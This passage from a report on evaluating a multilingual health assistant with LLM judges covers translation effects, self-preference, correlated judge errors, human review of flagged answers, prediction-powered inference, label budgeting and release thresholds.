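| Average of 11 languages | 64% | 77% | 79% |

These are large gains for a small model, but the scores without checklists come from another paper, so differences in set-up may account for some of the improvement. The method helped less with ordinary conversations, where average accuracy rose only from 72% to 75% and accuracy in German fell from 75% to 60%. CE-Judge scored literary translations better than Qwen alone but worse than M-Prometheus, a model trained as a judge.

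A checklist that takes five requests to the model instead of one could raise the company's cost from $0.02 to about $0.10 an answer. A generated checklist also has the same gaps as the model. For a question about diabetes tablets, for example, it may leave out fasting during Ramadan. Checklists from local writers are therefore better for cultural matters.

### Translating the answer into English

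A judge that reads Telugu poorly may do better with an English translation of the answer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) tested translation on a similar task, checking claims against evidence. Translating Romanian claims into English raised a Llama model's accuracy from 18% to 51%, still far below its 80% on claims in English. A Qwen model, which read Romanian better, improved less, from 34% to 43%.

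Translation can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. In *M-GATE* (2026), models translated English text into another language and back, and three judges scored the resulting English. The judges' average scores had a correlation of 0.80 with people's scores for the best-resourced languages and 0.78 for the least-resourced. The judges did about equally well on both because they saw only the English, so faults that disappeared in the translation back could not affect their scores.

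Translating text before judging it can make the judgments worse when the quality of the language itself matters. On the African translations, all four judges that Mehrabi and colleagues tested agreed less with people when they first translated the text into English than when they read the original with English instructions. For Qwen 2.5 32B, the correlation was 0.27 with translation and 0.40 without it. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found that a judge's scores for original and translated answers were close in better-resourced languages but differed somewhat more in Zulu, possibly because the translation lost information.

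Translating answers into English would hide several errors on the company's list. The familiar and respectful Telugu words for "you" both become "you", and clumsy sentences come out fluent. If a Swahili answer uses *saa mbili* to mean 2 o'clock, a translator that guesses the intended meaning will write "2 o'clock" and hide a six-hour error in the dose time. A bad translation can also make a good answer look wrong. The company can use the English version to check the medical content, but the judge or a local reader still needs to assess the original.

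### A different or stronger judge

The choice of judge had more effect than the choice of instructions, so comparing several models is often more useful than rewriting the instructions. Zubiaga and colleagues tested untrained judges on answers that people had scored in English and a model had then translated. In Basque, GPT-5.2's scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the human scores, and no other judge exceeded 0.44.

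A smaller model can be a better judge than a larger one. On the African translations, Qwen 2.5 32B agreed with people more than the 72B version did (which ran in a compressed form) under each of the four kinds of instruction for which Mehrabi and colleagues give detailed results. The company should therefore choose a judge by testing models against its own labels.

Running the same judge again helps much less. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges score 300 answers three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times to 97.3% of the answers, but its scores correlated with people's at only 0.28. Averaging repeated scores can remove random variation, but this judge had almost none.

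### Judges that favour their own model

A stronger judge may use the same model as the assistant, which creates a risk of self-preference, the tendency to rate output from its own model or a closely related one more highly than people do. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measured self-preference in seven languages, including Hindi and Yoruba, by comparing related judges with people and with unrelated judges.

For example, suppose people prefer model A's answer in 50% of comparisons, unrelated judges prefer it in 54%, and a judge based on model A prefers it in 60%. The related judge is 10 points above people, but unrelated judges are also 4 points above people, which leaves 6 points of self-preference. In *PRIMEAPE*, this remaining difference was positive for most pairs of judge and model. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that also handle images and found self-preference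 in all of them, as well as signs of it between different models in the Qwen family.

The problem may be worse in languages that models handle poorly. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) found this in translation tests, and suggests that a model with a weak command of a language relies on a few patterns of its own, which it then favours as a judge. An unrelated judge is also hardest to find in these languages. If only two or three models write good Telugu, one of them probably runs the assistant, and the others may be weaker or come from the same family. Using judges from a single family is common even in research. Of the 33 papers in the survey of multilingual judges, 10 used only GPT models.

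When a company evaluates a single assistant, the judge's measured error on the validation set already includes any self-preference, because the labelled answers come from that assistant. If the judge accepts 90% of them and the experts accept 85%, the judge is 5 points too lenient, whether or not self-preference is the cause. Self-preference is a bigger problem when the company compares its assistant with one based on another model, or moves the assistant to the judge's own model after the check. In both cases, the company needs human labels for answers from both systems.

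### Why several judges can be worth little more than one

A majority vote among judges, like one among evaluators, depends on their mistakes being independent, meaning that one judge's mistake on an answer doesn't make the others more likely to get it wrong. If three judges that are each right 90% of the time always fail on the same answers, their vote is also right only 90% of the time, and the company pays three times as much as it would for one judge.

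A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here, k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. ρ is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always fail together.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one English sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items. Each item had labels from 100 people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer judges, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on choosing the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and instructions to check labels for online shopping.

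| Panel | Correlation of errors | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine judges (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading and five weaker judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| 21 combinations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

In Kohli's study, a panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. On two similar tasks, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

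Choosing judges from different companies may not help much, since the most closely correlated pairs of judges in Kohli's panel came from different companies. Adding weaker judges made the panel in Hossain and colleagues' study more independent, but not always more accurate. The mixed panel was right on 91.5% of general questions, compared with 93.3% for the three leading judges, and on 71.3% of safety questions, compared with 68.0%. A panel can still do better than any of its members, as the one in *SynthAVE* did.

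Automated judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. In Tiwari's study, the two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.53 with each other, but only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average human score. The nine human raters agreed almost perfectly, so disagreement among the raters doesn't explain the gap. Both judges scored too high, by 23 and 10 points out of 100. They were small models scoring the output of GPT-2, a very old model, so stronger judges would probably come closer to human scores, but they could still share a bias.

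Another weakness of a majority vote is that it catches more bad answers than a single judge only if each judge catches more than half of them. Suppose three independent judges each notice 30% of the answers whose advice doesn't fit local life. A majority vote would catch only 22% of those answers. If one rejection were enough to fail an answer, the judges would catch 66%. But if each judge wrongly rejects 5% of good answers, the three together would reject 14% of them, so an expert should review those rejections.

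The company must also avoid counting three verdicts on each of 1,000 answers as 3,000 independent pieces of evidence. Hossain and colleagues found that this mistake made the difference between two systems appear statistically significant in up to 28% of comparisons where a correct test found no significant difference.

### Training a judge for one language

The most expensive remedy is to train a judge on scored examples. Zubiaga and colleagues used 100,000 examples in each of three languages, all written by GPT models and, for Spanish and Basque, machine-translated from English. On new Basque examples of the same kind, scores from a small trained judge (8 billion parameters) correlated with the reference scores at 0.74 to 0.81, depending on which of the paper's results one uses. The correlation for GPT-5.2 was 0.70.

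A model that already knew Basque and was then trained in English did better (0.76) than a general model trained in Basque (0.72). Training on all three languages together helped in Spanish and Basque but made judges worse in English.

These gains did not carry over well to a test on answers that people had scored. Training raised a small judge's correlation with people's scores in Basque from 0.21 to 0.31, about half of what GPT-5.2 achieved without training. But it lowered a 70-billion-parameter judge's correlation from 0.42 to 0.34 in Basque and from 0.59 to 0.44 in English. The larger judge gave the top score more often with each round of training, and it agreed less with people on factual accuracy and harmlessness, the qualities that matter most in health advice.

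Training therefore makes most sense for a team that judges many similar answers and has plenty of suitable examples. At $12 a label, having experts label even 10,000 Telugu answers would cost the company $120,000, which would also pay for ten full rounds of expert evaluation.

### Sending hard cases to people

The company can keep an imperfect judge if it sends the answers that the judge is likely to get wrong to people. It can use three kinds of flag:

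- **Low confidence.** The judge reports how sure it is, or changes its verdict when the company runs it again.
- **Disagreement.** Two or more judges give different verdicts.
- **Topic.** The answer concerns something that the judge handles badly, such as diet or fasting, whatever its verdict.

A flag is useful only if the judge is wrong more often on the flagged answers than on the rest, which the company can check on its labelled answers. For example, flagging the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence works well if they contain 40% of the judge's mistakes, but is no better than choosing at random if they contain only 10%. A judge as consistent as LLaMA-3-8B in Tiwari's study would almost never change its verdict, so running it again would flag very few answers.

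Disagreement among judges points to mistakes. At least one of Kohli's nine judges disagreed with the others on 681 of the 1,000 items, and the majority was wrong on about 251 of those. Sending all 681 to people would have caught 90% of the panel's errors, but they would have had to read two-thirds of the items. The judges were unanimous on the other 319 and wrong on 29 of them. If their errors had been independent, unanimous mistakes would have been very rare.

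Suppose the company has three judges evaluate its 1,000 Telugu answers, and experts read every answer that at least one judge rejects.

| Verdicts (illustrative) | Answers | Good | Bad | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three accept | 800 | 760 | 40 | Nobody reads them |
| The judges disagree | 150 | 60 | 90 | Experts read them |
| All three reject | 50 | 10 | 40 | Experts read them |

The experts read 200 answers for $2,400 and correct every judging mistake among them. The company then counts 870 acceptable answers, the 800 that all the judges accepted and the 70 good ones that the experts found. The assistant passes with 87%, but only 830 answers are good, so it should have failed with 83%. Better experts would make no difference, because the 40 bad answers still counted as acceptable are among the 800 that the experts don't read.

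A topic flag would catch some of these mistakes. If 300 of the 800 accepted answers are about diet, pregnancy or other sensitive topics, a local reader can check them for $900 at 3 minutes each. If 25 of the 40 bad answers are among them, the score falls to 84.5%, just below the bar. But this works only for topics the company already knows are difficult.

The company therefore also needs to check a random sample of the answers that nothing has flagged. Without the topic flag, experts could read 100 of the 800 accepted answers for $1,200 and would find about five bad ones. That suggests about 40 bad answers among the 800, with a likely range of 17 to 90, so the true score is probably between 78% and 85%. The sample is too small to settle the result, but it shows that the company can't rely on the 87%. The experts should receive the sampled and flagged answers mixed together, so that they don't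 read the unflagged ones less carefully.

People have to check the sample, because other judges may make the same mistakes. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranked English translations of texts in Pali, an ancient Indian language, so that reviewers with limited time could start with the riskiest. It used a majority vote of three models to decide which translations really contained errors. That can test whether the ranking finds errors that such models detect, but not errors they all miss.

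*Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (Kumar M, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines automatic rechecks with a human sample. It evaluates about 50,000 retail chatbot records a day and reruns the judge only when a result is incomplete or badly formatted. This saves money but doesn't catch wrong verdicts that are correctly formatted. The team therefore also had four people label 12,980 records without knowing which model had judged them. It drew these records at random from each of several groups to include the less common kinds. The company could likewise sample each topic separately, so that the sample includes rare but dangerous subjects such as children's doses.

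## Combining human labels with judge scores

So far, the company has used human labels to decide whether it can trust the judge. The same labels can also correct the judge's score. The judge evaluates all 1,000 Telugu answers, experts label a random sample of them, and the company uses that sample to estimate how far the judge's average is from the experts'. It then adjusts the judge's average by that amount.

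### Correcting the judge's average

The table reuses the ten answers from the earlier example of agreement. The judge accepted nine of them, and seven were actually acceptable. This time, experts label only five of the ten, chosen at random.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
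| Human label | | 1 | | 1 | 1 | | | 0 | | 0 | 0.6 |
| Human minus judge | | 0 | | 0 | 0 | | | −1 | | 0 | −0.2 |

Prediction-powered inference, a method that statisticians introduced in 2023, adds two of these averages:

estimate = judge's average over all answers + average of (human label − judge's verdict) over the labelled answers

The estimate here is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, which matches the true score partly by luck. There are 252 ways to choose five answers out of ten. In 140 of them, the experts label exactly one of the judge's two mistakes, and the estimate is 70%. In 56 they label both mistakes and the estimate is 50%, and in the other 56 they label neither and it is 90%. The estimate is called unbiased because its average over all 252 choices is 70%, the true score.

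If experts label a random sample of the answers, the average difference between their scores and the judge's is an unbiased estimate of the average difference over all the answers. Adding it to the judge's average over all the answers therefore gives an unbiased estimate of what the experts' average would be. A bad judge makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The sample must be random, because if experts label only the answers that look suspicious, the correction will be too large.

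A full correction can be less precise than ignoring the judge. Judge B, the weaker of the two judges compared earlier, is wrong on 9.5% of answers, so its differences from the human labels have a variance of about 0.095. The labels themselves have a variance of only 0.09 when 90% of answers are acceptable. The remedy is to give the judge a weight, w:

estimate = human average on labelled answers + w × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on labelled answers)

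Setting w = 1 gives the original formula, and setting w = 0 removes the judge's scores from it. For a yes-or-no judge, the best weight is the share of good answers among those it accepts minus the share among those it rejects. That is about 0.85 for Judge A (98% − 14%) and 0.47 for Judge B (94% − 47%).

With this weight, the method amounts to splitting the answers by the judge's verdict and using the labels to estimate the share of good answers in each group. If the estimated shares are 94.5% for the 905 answers Judge B accepted and 47.4% for the 95 it rejected, the estimated total is 855 + 45 = 900 good answers.

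The precision depends on R², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. If θ is the true share of acceptable answers, n the number of labels and N the number of answers judged, then:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n × [1 − (1 − n/N) × R²])

When R² is 0, this is the ordinary margin for n human labels. R² is about 0.7 for Judge A and 0.2 for Judge B.

### Correcting from known error rates

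An older correction starts from the judge's error rates. Let p be the share of good answers that the judge accepts and q the share of bad answers that it rejects. The judge accepts a share p of the good answers and 1 − q of the bad ones, so it reports θp + (1 − θ)(1 − q). Solving for θ gives:

true share = (observed share + q − 1) / (p + q − 1)

Judge B accepts 95% of good answers and rejects 50% of bad ones. It accepted 86% of the answers from an assistant whose true score was 80%. The formula recovers the true score: (0.86 + 0.5 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.5 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.45 = 0.80.

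*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction and gives a margin of error that accounts for uncertainty from both the judged answers and the labels used to estimate p and q. In the paper's simulations, a 95% range around the judge's raw score almost never contained the true score, while the corrected range contained it about 95% of the time.

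The formula's weakness is that it divides by 0.45, which more than doubles every error in the numerator, including those from estimating p and q. The table compares the methods when 90% of 1,000 answers are acceptable and experts label 200 chosen at random. In the last row, the 200 labeled answers come from outside the 1,000.

| Method (illustrative) | Margin with Judge A | Margin with Judge B |
|---|---|---|
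| 200 human labels, no judge | 4.2 points | 4.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 2.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Error-rate correction | 3.5 points | 9.0 points |

With Judge B, the error-rate correction is much less precise than the labels alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive a condition for beating human labels. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right more than 85% of the time in the best case, when half of the answers are acceptable, and about 93% of the time when 90% are acceptable. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

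One advantage of the correction is that the labelled answers don't need the same mix of good and bad as the answers being evaluated, so the company could use its enlarged validation set of 300 good and 100 bad answers. Plain prediction-powered inference would give the wrong score with that set, because it only works if the labelled mix is typical. Lee, Zeng and colleagues' rule for dividing labels also gives about one bad answer for every three good ones for either judge. Even with this split, Judge B's margin would be 6.7 points.

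This flexibility requires assuming that p and q stay the same. Suppose the company measured Judge A on last month's release, where it rejected 85% of bad answers. The new release makes subtler mistakes, and the judge rejects only half of them. If the true score is now 80%, Judge A reports 88.8% and the corrected score is 88.4%, so the assistant wrongly passes the 85% bar even after the correction.

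*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can happen with real models. It compares Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Based on those answers, Gemma was 4.8 points better. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at judging Gemma's answers (p + q − 1 = 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38).

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% range |
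|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Error-rate correction with shared rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Error-rate correction with separate rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting the models' scores with one shared pair of error rates gave a worse result than the raw scores, and the problem wasn't visible from the range. Prediction-powered inference, which used labels for each model's own answers, found the right winner but overstated its lead, and the range narrowly excluded the true value. Even an unbiased method can miss on a single sample, because it is right only on average over many random samples.

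On mathematics questions, the two models were almost tied and the judge's quality did not differ significantly between them. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with a range that excluded a tie. Fiedler therefore uses a check of p + q − 1 to detect problems with sharing a correction, not to prove that sharing is safe.

The company would make the same mistake if it applied the judge's English error rates to Telugu. It should use human labels from the language and release it is evaluating, and can then use prediction-powered inference.

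### How many labels the judge saves

Kim turns the method into a formula for planning an evaluation:

1/n\* = (1/N) × [1 + ((1 − π)/π) × (1 − R²)]

N is the number of answers the judge evaluates, and π is the share of them that experts also label. The human-equivalent sample size, n\*, is the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a judge. The 1 in the brackets stands for the uncertainty that would remain if experts labelled all N answers. The other term is the penalty for leaving some unlabelled, which shrinks as experts label more or the judge gets better. Solving for the number of labels gives:

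labels needed = n\*(1 − R²) / (1 − R² × n\*/N)

Suppose the judge evaluates all 1,000 answers in one language, and the company wants the precision that 400 human labels would give. If 90% of answers are acceptable, that means a margin of error of 2.9 points. For Judge A, (1 − π)/π must equal 1.5/0.3, or 5, so π is 1/6 and experts label one answer in six.

| Illustrative case | R² | Labels needed | Cost at $12 a label | Minimum with unlimited answers |
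|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | | 400 | $4,800 | 400 |
| With Judge A | 0.7 | 167 | $2,004 | 120 |
| With Judge B | 0.2 | 348 | $4,176 | 320 |

Judge A reduces the number of human labels needed by 58%, and Judge B by only 13%. The judge's verdicts add $20, and setup costs $3,000. The company needs new labels for each release, so the savings recur in each monthly round. They would cover the setup cost in the second round with Judge A and in the fifth with Judge B.

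The last column is the floor, n\*(1 − R²), which the number of labels approaches as the judge evaluates more answers. Getting closer to it rarely saves much. Doubling the set to 2,000 answers would reduce the number of labels needed with Judge A from 167 to 140, saving $324, but preparing another 1,000 test cases would cost $12,500 at an average of $12.50 each. The larger set makes sense only if the company already has suitable questions, such as real messages it has permission to use.

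The main risk in using the formula is a wrong R². If the company expects 0.7, buys 167 labels and then finds that R² is 0.2, its estimate is only as precise as one from 200 human labels, with a margin of error of 4.2 points instead of 2.9. The estimate is still unbiased, so the company can accept the wider margin or buy more labels. Kim advises planning with a cautiously low R², which is wise when a pilot contains few bad answers. The formula also assumes that the human labels are correct, so it cannot correct mistakes that the experts share.

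R² can differ a lot between languages. In one comparison by Zubiaga and colleagues, a small judge trained in English had correlations with the reference scores of 0.84 in English, 0.77 in Spanish and 0.59 in Basque. The R² values are 0.70, 0.59 and 0.34. If the judge correlated equally well with human labels, the same precision would take 166 labels in English, 216 in Spanish and 305 in Basque. The reference scores came from GPT-4o, so the correlations with human labels could be lower.

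A high agreement rate does not guarantee a high R². If 90% of answers were acceptable, a judge that accepted 90% at random would agree with the experts on 82% of them, and its average score would be correct. But its R² would be 0, so it would save no labels. R² also depends on the assistant. If the share of acceptable answers rose from 90% to 99% and Judge A's error rates stayed the same, Judge A's R² would fall from 0.7 to 0.3, because a larger share of the answers it rejected would be acceptable.

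### Why the saving is often less than half

A judge can help only to a limited extent when the evaluated model is strong. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that R² is at most 0.5 if the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's score. The judge can then save at most half of the human labels, however many answers it evaluates.

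A simplified version of the proof has three steps.

1. Someone who sees only the judge's verdict can guess the human label in four ways: follow the judge, do the opposite, always guess "acceptable", or always guess "unacceptable". If the agreement rate is AG, these guesses are wrong with probability 1 − AG, AG, 1 − θ and θ. When AG is between 0.5 and θ, the smallest of the four is 1 − θ. The judge is therefore no help in guessing individual labels, because always guessing "acceptable" does at least as well.
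2. The verdicts can still separate likelier from less likely answers. Let r be the share of good answers among those with a given verdict. The variance of the human labels in that group is r(1 − r). The smaller of r and 1 − r is the error rate of the best guess, and the larger is at least one half, so the variance is at least half the error rate. Averaged over both groups, it is at least (1 − θ)/2.
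3. The variance of all the human labels is θ(1 − θ). The share that the judge leaves unexplained is therefore at least (1 − θ)/2 divided by θ(1 − θ), or 1/(2θ). R² is at most 1 − 1/(2θ), which can't exceed 0.5 because θ is at most 1.

For an assistant with 90% acceptable answers, the limit is 0.44, so a judge that agrees with experts on at most 90% of answers would leave the company paying for at least 56 of every 100 labels. A better formula wouldn't help, because Dorner and colleagues also proved that, with yes-or-no verdicts and randomly chosen labels, no unbiased method is more precise than prediction-powered inference with the best weight.

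They then calculated the largest possible saving on real benchmarks. On MMLU, the evaluated model passed a question if its answer matched the judge's own answer. The best judges of mid-2024 doubled the value of the human labels only when they judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and the gain was often far smaller. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the value of the human labels nearly doubled for some models but never fully doubled.

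These models are old, but the proof does not depend on their age. A newer judge avoids the limit only if it is more accurate at judging than the evaluated model is at the task. Three situations allow larger savings.

The first is a task that is easier to judge than to do. The company's judge may have a reference answer and notes from local writers, while the assistant has to answer without them. Judge A, for example, is wrong on about 3% of answers, while the assistant fails on 10%. If a judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the evaluated model, each human label can be worth at most 2/ε labels used without a judge, instead of 2. For Judge A the limit is about 7, but its R² of 0.7 makes each label worth only about 3.4, even with unlimited answers to judge.

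Weaker models are another exception, because a leading model can judge them well. A company might choose a small, cheap assistant for a simple service and use a much stronger model to evaluate it. The saving would shrink if the company later upgraded the assistant.

The company can also improve its sampling, for example by dividing the answers into topics and correcting the judge's scores separately for each topic. A judge that is weak overall may still be strong on some topics. But when GPT-4 judged two stronger models, Claude and Llama 3.1 405B, using its scores helped less than doubling the number of human labels would have in all 57 subjects of MMLU. When those models judged GPT-4, the gain was greater than from doubling the labels in six subjects with Claude as the judge and in one with Llama.

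More detailed verdicts increase the saving a little. When Dorner and colleagues used the probability that Llama 3.1 405B gave to each answer, instead of a yes or no, the saving grew. It exceeded one half when the judge evaluated Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge, but not when it evaluated the stronger Claude 3.5. The company could ask its judge for a score from 0 to 100 and calculate R² from those scores.

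### Dividing labels among languages and topics

Human labels are more useful where the judge is weak. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 answers, where the judge's R² is 0.8 in one group and 0.3 in the other. The target is 200 human-equivalent labels for the combined average.

| Way of dividing the labels | Group with R² of 0.8 | Group with R² of 0.3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most labels where the judge is strong | 150 | 45 | 195 |
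| Same share of each group | 51 | 51 | 102 |
| Best division | 33 | 61 | 94 |

The best division needs fewer than half as many labels as the worst of the three, but only eight fewer than an equal split. Across the cases Kim examined, it saved at most 12.9% compared with labelling the same share of each group. The main lesson is to avoid using labels where the judge already does well.

The best division gives each group labels in proportion to √(1 − R²). In the example, this is 0.45 for the first group and 0.84 for the second, so the second gets nearly twice as many labels. This holds when human labels vary equally in both groups. If one group has many more bad answers, it needs more labels for that reason too.

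This division gives the most precise average over both groups, but the company needs a separate result for each of its six languages. The table assumes 1,000 judged answers and a target of 400 human-equivalent labels per language.

| Languages (illustrative) | Assumed R² | Labels needed in each | Human-equivalent size with 255 labels in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, French | 0.7 | 167 | 533 |
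| Japanese, Hindi | 0.5 | 250 | 406 |
| Swahili, Telugu | 0.2 | 348 | 300 |

Both plans use 1,530 labels and cost $18,360, compared with $28,800 for 400 labels in every language without a judge. But dividing the labels equally among the languages would make the English result more precise than necessary and leave Swahili and Telugu with a margin of error of 3.4 points instead of 2.9. Kim's rule for a combined average would give Telugu about 1.6 times as many labels as English, while reporting a separate result for each language requires about 2.1 times as many.

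Within one language, Kim's rule fits well because the company needs a single score for all topics. The two groups could be Telugu questions about doses and symptoms, which the judge handles well, and Telugu questions about diet, fasting and pregnancy. Experts would label about twice as many answers from the second group as from the first.

Answers can have different chances of being labelled as long as the company sets those chances and corrects for them. Kim's estimator divides each difference between the human label and the judge's verdict by that answer's chance of being labelled by experts. In the earlier example, experts read a random 100 of the 800 answers that three judges had accepted, so the difference for each of those 100 would count eight times.

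The company should decide how many labels to collect before it looks at the score, because checking the score repeatedly as labels come in can mislead it. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on evaluating AI with these methods assumes that earlier results do not influence which items people judge next. The paper develops a method for ranking models in projects that choose each new comparison based on earlier results.

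### Comparing releases and working with few labels

Some newer methods adapt these ideas to particular problems, such as finding out whether a new release is better than the old one. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) apply prediction-powered inference to the difference between two systems' scores on the same input in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* The share of labels saved is then roughly the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences. A judge that is good at scoring single answers can still save few labels if it can't tell which of two similar answers is better.

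A method that combines human labels with automatic scores was tested on six sets of translations, with 20 to 200 labelled passages and 800 others that had only automatic scores. With GEMBA, which asks a language model to score translations, the 95% ranges based on automatic scores alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The combined method's ranges contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human labels alone.

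As with human evaluation alone, both releases should answer the same questions. Using different questions for each system increased the variance of the combined estimate by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the set. The method also needs enough human labels, because in simulations with few labels the usual statistical test too often found differences that did not exist. For small samples, Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test, which compares the observed difference with those that result from randomly reversing the signs of the data. It is more reliable in these cases but detects fewer real differences.

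*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, meant for teams that can afford very few labels. It estimates the system's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, choosing the values that best fit all the data. It also restricts the judge's error rates to a plausible range calculated from the labelled answers, which prevents a few unusual labels from pulling the estimate towards implausible error rates. For example, if the judge rejected 17 of 20 bad answers, the method would allow only rejection rates between about 72% and 91%.

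In tests on toxic comments and unsafe replies, the restriction reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with prediction-powered inference and similar methods. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced it by up to about 30%. Most of the gain came when there were few human labels.

The method doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate. If the true error rates lie outside the chosen range, the estimate is off, and more data won't correct it while the range stays fixed. Shen and colleagues show that misestimating the rate at which the judge rejects good answers matters most when failures are rare, as they should be for a health assistant close to release. The company could use this method in its smaller monthly rounds to detect large drops in quality. For a Telugu score within a few points of 85%, it would be safer to pay for more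 human labels on randomly chosen answers and use prediction-powered inference.

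## Deciding whether automated evaluation is enough for release

Automated scores are enough for a release decision if the judge's error in the language being tested could not plausibly change whether the system meets the release threshold, or if a wrong decision would cost less than the human labels needed to prevent it. Otherwise, the company should buy human labels before deciding.

### How high the judge's score has to be

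Suppose only 80% of the assistant's Telugu answers are acceptable, which is too few for release. Judge B, the weaker of the two judges compared earlier, would rate 86% of the answers acceptable and pass the assistant, while Judge A would rate 81.8% acceptable and fail it.

The company can avoid the mistake with Judge B by calculating what each judge would report for an assistant exactly at the bar:

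reported score at the bar = 0.85 × p + 0.15 × (1 − q)

As before, p is the share of good answers the judge accepts and q is the share of bad ones it rejects. For Judge B (p = 95%, q = 50%), the result is 88.3%, so a reported score of 86% suggests the assistant is below the bar.

The error rates are estimates from a validation set of 300 good and 100 bad answers, so Judge B might really accept 97% of good answers and reject only 40% of bad ones. An assistant exactly at the bar would then score 91.5%. Chance could add another 1.7 points when the judge evaluates 1,000 answers, so the company should release on Judge B's scores alone only if they reach about 93%.

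| Illustrative case | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported score when 80% of answers are acceptable | 81.8% | 86.0% |
| Reported score at the bar, with estimated error rates | 86.0% | 88.3% |
| Reported score at the bar, with the most lenient plausible error rates | 87.9% | 91.5% |
| Reported score needed for release without new labels | 90.0% | 93.2% |
| True score that would typically produce it | 90% | 96% |

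An assistant that gives acceptable answers 90% of the time has about an even chance of passing without new labels if Judge A is used. It would need 96% to have the same chance with Judge B, and few systems will reach that.

This test is cautious because it assumes that several estimates are all off in the unfavourable direction at once. It is meant for a release without its own human labels, and it works only if the judge's error rates have not changed since the last check. If experts have labelled a random sample of the new answers, the company should instead use the corrected score described in the previous section, which is more precise.

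### Comparing the cost of labels with the cost of a mistake

Suppose Telugu scores 90.5% with Judge B, which is too low for release without new labels. Correcting for the judge's error rates gives 90%, with a margin of error of 6.7 points. That leaves about a 7% chance that the true score is below 85%. New labels that reduce the margin to 2.9 points would cost $4,176 and take about 70 expert hours, or just under two weeks for two experts each working 20 hours a week.

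The company can compare that price with the expected loss:

expected loss = chance that the release is wrong × cost of a wrong release

If the assistant gives 100,000 answers a month in Telugu, a true score of 80% instead of 85% means 5,000 more bad answers a month. If one in 1,000 of these causes $10,000 of harm and the company takes three months to notice, the wrong release would cost $150,000. At a 7% chance of a wrong release, the expected loss is $10,500. The labels are worth buying if they would prevent at least 40% of that loss.

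For an assistant that suggests recipes, a wrong release might cost $5,000 in complaints and repairs. The expected loss would be $350, so the company could release it without the labels.

Nobody can estimate these costs precisely, but a rough figure is often enough. At a 7% risk of a wrong release, labels that reliably prevented it would pay for themselves if the mistake cost more than about $60,000. The calculation should include harm to patients. If the company counts only its own refunds and complaints, it will buy too few labels, because patients bear most of the harm.

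### Different decisions need different evidence

When a company compares two versions of its assistant, an LLM judge that is equally lenient towards both can still pick the better one. A judge that prefers one version's style may choose the worse one. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) tested health chatbots for India and found that people preferred Qwen3, while LLM judges favoured Sarvam-M, an Indian model. It attributes the difference to style.

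One such preference is for longer answers. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) had five LLM judges and six Rwandan clinicians score answers to questions from community health workers. When an answer was one standard deviation longer, the odds of a higher score rose by 20% with the clinicians, by 157% with Claude Opus 4.1 and by 238% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The LLM judges had instructions to ignore length. If the company's new version writes longer answers, the company needs human labels for both versions.

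The evaluators who compare two versions of a system should resemble the people who will use it, because users differ in the answers they prefer. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* reports that, according to community organizations, health workers tended to want short answers, while patients and carers wanted longer, more reassuring ones.

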